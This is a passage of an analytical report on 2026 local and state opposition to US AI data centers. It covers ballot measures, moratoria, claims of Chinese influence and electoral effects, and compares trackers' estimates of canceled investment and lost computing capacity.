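A developer that loses in one town can try another, as Tract did, so opponents have sought rules that cover a whole town or state. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The idea may return, because the incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

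New York and Texas took narrower approaches. New York has a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the kind that companies such as Amazon and Google build or rent, and Texas has a pause and audit of grid connections. Texas may now go much further, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a complete pause. The data site Cleanview estimated that this could affect up to 88.4 GW of planned projects, depending on how Hinojosa carries it out.

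In Ohio, campaigners proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW. They failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures by July 2026 and now aim for the November 2027 ballot, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). The Trump administration wants one national standard to replace state AI laws, but its proposals still leave decisions about data center sites to states and towns.

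Local ballot measures have succeeded far more often than statewide proposals. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and 40 went against data centers, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that CNBC also counted 41 measures and that Bloomberg also found only one town siding with the industry. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures.

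| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Requirement that voters approve large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
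| Non-binding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other approval for a particular site | 6 | Rejected |
| Review requirement for certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected, the industry's only win |

Six earlier votes in 2026 had also gone against data centers. One, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave residents a say over tax incentives. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two more measures in December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on one.

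The November result is lopsided partly because of where the votes took place. In a September count of 38 measures, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition, and people are most likely to organize a petition where opposition is already strong. Even so, the margins were wide, with 77 percent of all voters siding against data centers (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). The practical effect will depend on how many developers wanted to build in those towns, and nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Some of the Ohio votes killed existing proposals, while others were precautions by towns that had watched their neighbors.

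### Whether the opposition is homegrown

When asked on September 10, 2026, why people do not want data centers near them, President Trump told Fox News that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing." Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had already blamed "foreign source dark money." But in June, Trump had rejected the claim that China was behind the opposition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026).

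In June 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. The accounts were probably run by a Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and complained about electricity costs, but few people engaged with their posts. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that "the debate existed already" and that there was no sign the operation had succeeded (Brumfiel 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*).

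Evidence that China pays local activists is weaker. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a huge data center in Utah, accused the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah of working for the Chinese government and receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. The group denied it, and its tax filings show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had taken in each year for a decade.

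PolitiFact reviewed the main reports behind claims of Chinese influence on the opposition and judged that politicians were exaggerating (Tuquero 2026, *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?*). Even Sam Lyman, who wrote one of those reports for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, has acknowledged "an organic opposition," according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the review. A stronger version of the claim is about funding. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds American activist groups that now campaign against data centers, and that these groups have helped block projects in one or two places. He still considers the overall effect small.

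The timing supports Masley. Voters in Cascade Locks recalled their port officials in 2023, and Warrenton replaced its council in 2024, well before the winter of 2025–26, when the accounts that OpenAI found were active. Opposition later grew rapidly. Heatmap News found registered voters evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center nearby, but by May 2026, 21 percent were in favor and 71 percent were opposed. Gallup also found in 2026 that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their communities. A foreign campaign could have amplified this growth, but posts that few people read are unlikely to have caused a shift that large, especially while power prices were rising.

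The opposition also crosses party lines, at least locally. Data Center Watch reviewed statements by elected officials in districts with large proposed projects and found that 55 percent of those who had publicly opposed the projects were Republicans. Most large projects are in Republican states, so this does not show that Republicans are more hostile, but it is evidence against calling the opposition a left-wing movement. National politics has become more divided. In September 2026, Trump called opponents "backwards and poor" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’*), while Democrats regularly attacked Republicans over data centers and many Republican candidates tried to distance themselves from the industry.

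### Whether data centers decide elections

People who think data centers can decide a major election point mainly to Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." In an August memo, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that the issue was "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," Fortune (2026) reported. Brown won, as did Hinojosa in Texas, and AI groups that spent millions of dollars on the midterms gained little from it, by Ruddock's account.

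But Democrats won in most places that year, regardless of local issues. By November 5 they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide. They had also used the message almost everywhere it might help. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) cites a count of 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertising about holding technology companies to account, much of it about data centers. When a party runs on the same theme in most close races and wins most of them, the results cannot show how much the theme helped. Heatmap News concludes that data centers probably changed few votes. The Republican memo is evidence of what strategists feared, but a campaign committee has reasons to blame a defeat on something other than the party's candidate or president.

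The ballot measures support the same conclusion. Several in Ohio passed with more than 70 percent of the vote, which usually requires support from both parties' voters. Many of those people could reject a data center directly and still vote for their usual party. Local races are different because a town council or port authority decides few things as large as a data center, and its members can lose their seats over one vote. Georgia's utility commission falls in between, since its members have a narrow job that directly affects the utility bills people complain about. The 2025 Georgia results are better evidence than those of 2026 because they came before the national Democratic wave.

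### What has worked for developers

Some developers have overcome local opposition by scaling back their proposals. DC Blox proposed a $500 million data center of up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County, Virginia. After complaints about noise and appearance, the planning commission postponed its decision, and the company withdrew the proposal in November 2024. Three months later it proposed a single-story building of 65,000 square feet, farther from homes and on a part of the property that needed no rezoning. The new project still needed site plan approval.

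Other developers have kept their plans after a refusal and later won approval. Fort Worth's zoning commission narrowly opposed a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. Offering better terms has been less successful, at least when developers have done so late. Beale's promises on water did not save its deal with Tucson, and the Gateway's developers were still revising their promises on the night of the vote. Tract's second attempt in Buckeye suggests that talking to officials before announcing a plan works better. Going to court did not help the Gateway's developers.

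A zoning approval may also just move the dispute to the next permit. In Fairfax County, Virginia, officials indefinitely deferred Starwood Capital's $165 million Plaza 500 data center in November 2022. Starwood filed again in 2024 and won initial approval from county supervisors that September. The data center still needed a substation and transmission lines near homes, and by December neighbors were opposing them.

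## How much AI computing capacity the opposition has cost

Most estimates of what local opposition has cost the industry are in dollars, and the best known come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. It counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The headline totals include both blocked and delayed projects.

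| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* gives both values for 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives the number of projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives the first-quarter figures for 2026. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some projects twice. The fall in the second quarter of 2026 may not mean that opposition weakened. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. But Data Center Watch looks for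 opposition, so it is likely to notice contested projects first.

### Inside the first $64 billion

The first report from Data Center Watch describes its 16 projects individually, so its total can be checked. Thirteen have a dollar value, adding up to $17.8 billion blocked and $46.7 billion delayed. Three projects make up 79 percent of the total: the Digital Gateway at $24.7 billion, Tract's Arizona campus at $14 billion, and a $12 billion campus that Culpeper Acquisitions proposed in Culpeper County, Virginia. The total therefore depends heavily on a few uncertain figures. Replacing the Gateway figure with its developers' own estimate of $100 billion would raise the total to about $140 billion, while using the lowest press estimate for the Gateway, $5 billion, would cut it to about $45 billion.

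Several "delayed" projects already had important approvals when the report came out. Powhatan County, Virginia, had approved a $3 billion campus 3–2. Santa Clara, California, had approved a data center after a five-month delay, and the $79 million listed for it is what the developer paid for the property. Two of the "blocked" developers, Tract and DC Blox, had already announced replacements. The labels could also understate the damage, since the report counted the Gateway only as delayed and the developers later abandoned it.

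Data Center Watch warned that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies these cases, because utility service, tax incentives and market conditions also affect a project. The dollar total is not adjusted for those factors.

### Why the counts disagree

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure of more than $260 billion, excluding projects that are only delayed. About $130 billion of that was canceled in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, counted $64 billion for the same quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments denied seven of the 16 projects in Relae's count and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

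Relae's and Heatmap's totals probably differ partly because they count different things. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), which Relae published under its old name, sets out the company's rules. They cover only AI data centers, generally of at least 100 MW where the developer has disclosed a capacity. Opposition must be a primary or substantial cause of the outcome, so a project that failed for lack of a grid connection does not qualify. Heatmap describes its total as data center investment canceled "after sustained local opposition," which is a broader category with a looser test of cause.

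The difference in how Relae and Heatmap value projects should narrow the gap between their totals. When a developer gives no price, Relae estimates one from the planned power or floor area. Heatmap says its total is probably too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose a value.

A single large project could also explain much of the difference. QTS abandoned the Digital Gateway on July 2, 2026, the second day of the quarter. If one service recorded the loss on that date at the developers' figure of $100 billion, and the other used $24.7 billion or dated the loss to Compass's withdrawal in April, their totals would differ by at least $75 billion, which is more than the actual gap of $66 billion.

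The counts are also not independent, because Gutierrez drew candidate projects from both Data Center Watch and Heatmap. Gutierrez's list has 46 projects, worth $137 billion to $172 billion, that opposition blocked or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Fourteen of these had stalled rather than ended. The list includes Tucson's Project Blue as "withdrawn and revised," although the campus is now under construction.

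Relae's total has since grown. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, puts it at $271 million since 2024, almost certainly an error for $271 billion. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* had already put the total above $170 billion in May, before the third quarter's $64 billion. The research firm STL Partners gives a much lower figure, about $77 billion for US delays and cancellations together, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026).

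### From dollars to gigawatts

Even a reliable dollar total would be a poor measure of lost computing. As Gutierrez notes, an announced investment may or may not include land, on-site power plants and computer equipment, and may cover one phase or the full campus. Two Virginia projects on Data Center Watch's first list, in Powhatan and Henrico counties, both come to $10 million per MW. The 5 GW Digital Gateway comes to about $5 million per MW using Data Center Watch's value and $20 million using the developers'.

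Capacity figures are scarcer than project counts. Heatmap Pro, the market intelligence service behind Heatmap's counts, found 25 projects canceled in 2025 that together would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Only 15 of Relae's 46 projects had a disclosed capacity, and those 15 totaled about 8.2 GW.

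S&P Global expected US data centers' demand for utility power to reach 82.3 GW in 2026, up 28 percent, or about 18 GW, from a year earlier. The projects canceled in 2025 equal roughly a quarter of that growth, but they would not all have opened in one year, and some of the demand will have gone to other sites.

Heatmap does not give a comparable gigawatt figure for its 2026 total of $260 billion. At $12 million per MW, the rate Relae uses for its own estimates, that total would be about 22 GW. This would be a large loss if the projects were real and nothing replaced them. The estimate would be lower if some of the announced values included servers, and higher if the projects without a disclosed value were large.

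### Two views of the cancellations

Heatmap argues that the opposition may be taking "a meaningful bite" out of the AI boom. It says about half the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled and that roughly $1 trillion of investment faces sustained or meaningful opposition. It compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies are expected to spend in 2026. But a canceled campus might have taken many years to build, so its full value is not comparable with one year's spending.

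The 2026 cancellations are better compared with the total for planned projects. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts the US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030 at about $3 trillion. The cancellations equal less than 9 percent of that, though many of the planned projects may never be built for other reasons.

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the cancellations have barely affected how much capacity will open. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that over six months, the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that hyperscalers such as Amazon and Google build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for rented sites.

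According to SemiAnalysis, most cancellations involve announced capacity, meaning sites a developer has made public whether or not it has secured land, power, financing and equipment. SemiAnalysis cites Compass's withdrawal from Prince William County as an example. It also gives little weight to most moratoria because they cover places where few companies planned to build. Maine's vetoed statewide ban would have affected less than 5 MW.

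The article was mainly a reply to claims based on data from Sightline Climate, a data intelligence firm. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's February 2026 warning that up to half the data center projects due worldwide that year could face delays. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In April, Bloomberg cited Sightline's estimate that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Other outlets then wrote that half of the data centers had been canceled.

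Knuhtsen and colleagues answer that satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction for the two largest hyperscalers alone. They add that much of the missing capacity was never likely to open in 2026. For example, one developer had announced that 300 MW of a 5 GW campus in Texas would open that year, but images showed no work on the site.

SemiAnalysis is right to distinguish delayed projects from canceled ones. Sightline's warning also covered shortages of power and grid equipment, so even if it were accurate, it would not isolate the effect of local opposition. But SemiAnalysis's main evidence is that its own forecast has stayed stable, and that forecast depends on a private model and could be consistently wrong. The test will be how much capacity is running at the end of 2026.

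Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Data Center Watch sells reports with project-level data, Heatmap Pro sells tracking of local opposition, and Relae advises developers on how to avoid it. All three gain customers if opposition looks dangerous. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast to technology companies and investors, and its article repeatedly presents rival estimates as careless work done with AI tools.

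### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

SemiAnalysis accepts that opposition can delay a serious project. Its example is Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis doesn't expect first power until 2029.

The campus was to run on its own two gas-fired power plants. Under the permit applications, each plant would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a "major source" of pollution. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed cleaner fuel cells instead.

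The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and environmental groups intervened. In May the commission began a full review, which meant gas could not arrive by the contract date of August 15.

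Opposition was only part of the cause, because the permit applications were weak from the start and any new pipeline would have needed a route. But SemiAnalysis says organized opponents slowed every step, and its forecast is roughly two years later than Oracle's. That two-year difference is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that opposition usually adds "months" to a well-financed project.

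### Whether the canceled projects were real

SemiAnalysis treats a project as likely to be built once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power and permits. It says nearly all the publicized cancellations fell well short of that standard, with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. Many proposals are speculative. In Texas, for example, the grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, mostly data centers, by April 2026, while the state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of those requests to be phantom demand.

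However, a missing equipment order does not prove that a project was speculative. A developer that still needs a rezoning has good reason not to buy transformers yet, so any project that opponents stop early will look speculative. Some of the canceled projects also had a credible user. Google planned a campus of about $1 billion in Franklin Township, Indiana, and used a shell company to hide its name for nearly six months, as Gutierrez recounts. It withdrew minutes before the deciding council vote in September 2025. Amazon's data center in Warrenton, Virginia, had a special use permit until a court ruled the permit illegal.

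In these examples, opponents stopped plans by companies with the money to carry them out. Determining how many of the canceled gigawatts belonged to such companies would require knowing each project's grid agreement, customer and financing, which developers usually keep private.

### Whether the demand moves elsewhere

A company that loses a site still wants the computing capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues say large developers hold land in several places, withdraw before a vote that other counties could cite, and move to a friendlier jurisdiction. Google's withdrawal in Indiana fits this account, since a denial would have barred it from reapplying for a year, while withdrawing let it reapply after three months. Some projects go ahead at the original site despite opposition. Fortune reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted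 against it.

The trackers do not measure well how projects move from one site to another. Relae and Data Center Watch both treat Tract's second Arizona campus as separate from the one the company withdrew. That makes sense for counting local fights, but total lost investment is a poor measure of lost capacity unless replacement projects are subtracted.

Moving also takes time. Tract and DC Blox each announced a replacement about three months after withdrawing, but SemiAnalysis says that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center, and that a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A company with another powered site ready may lose only months, while one that has to find land and join a new queue for power could lose years.

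### Whether power and equipment are the tighter limits

If the industry cannot get enough power or equipment for all its projects, canceling one may free supplies for another. Several major manufacturers of grid equipment have orders for the next three to four years, and SemiAnalysis expects the next buyer to take any place in line a canceled project gives up. In that case, a canceled campus costs its developer money without reducing the country's total capacity. Power is also short, and Morgan Stanley estimates that US data center developers could lack 32 GW by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026).

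This argument works better for transformers than for land with power, because a manufacturer can ship a transformer to another state but nobody can move a grid connection. Opponents also fight power infrastructure. Data Center Watch counts campaigns against transmission lines and power plants as data center opposition, and the dispute in New Mexico was over turbines and a pipeline. Local opposition may therefore have caused some of the delay that analysts attribute to power shortages.

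### When the losses would appear

Construction figures from late 2026 show no national slowdown. US spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, up 94 percent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). The Census Bureau's construction figures exclude the servers and racks inside the buildings (Downing, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, 2026), so they are a better guide to building activity than announced investment, though higher construction prices would also raise them.

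Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs* lists $160 billion of projects due to start in the fourth quarter, though planned starts can slip. In Texas, nearly $90 billion of projects were already under construction when the state paused approvals, and the company expects the pause to have little effect on them (*Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*).

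In February, Innis (2026) reported in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* that construction in the major North American markets had fallen for the first time since 2020, while vacancies had reached a record low. Innis attributed the decline to project delays, which can have many causes. By August, research from three industry analysts showed construction accelerating again, according to *Data Center Expansion Finds Its Contours* (Vincent, 2026).

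Most data centers now under construction use land and permits that developers secured before the cancellations of 2026. A site refused that year might not have opened until 2029 or 2030, so its loss would not affect SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis places most early-stage projects in 2028 or later. EconoTimes reports that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing and that those planned for 2028 or later face more regulatory risk, especially in Texas and Georgia.

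Heatmap and SemiAnalysis can therefore both be largely right. Opposition has probably reduced the capacity opening in 2026 and 2027 by very little, apart from exceptions such as Oracle's campus. The reduction may be much larger from 2028, when companies would have needed some of the sites they are losing now. Its size depends on how many canceled projects had a realistic source of power and how quickly their developers can find the same power elsewhere.
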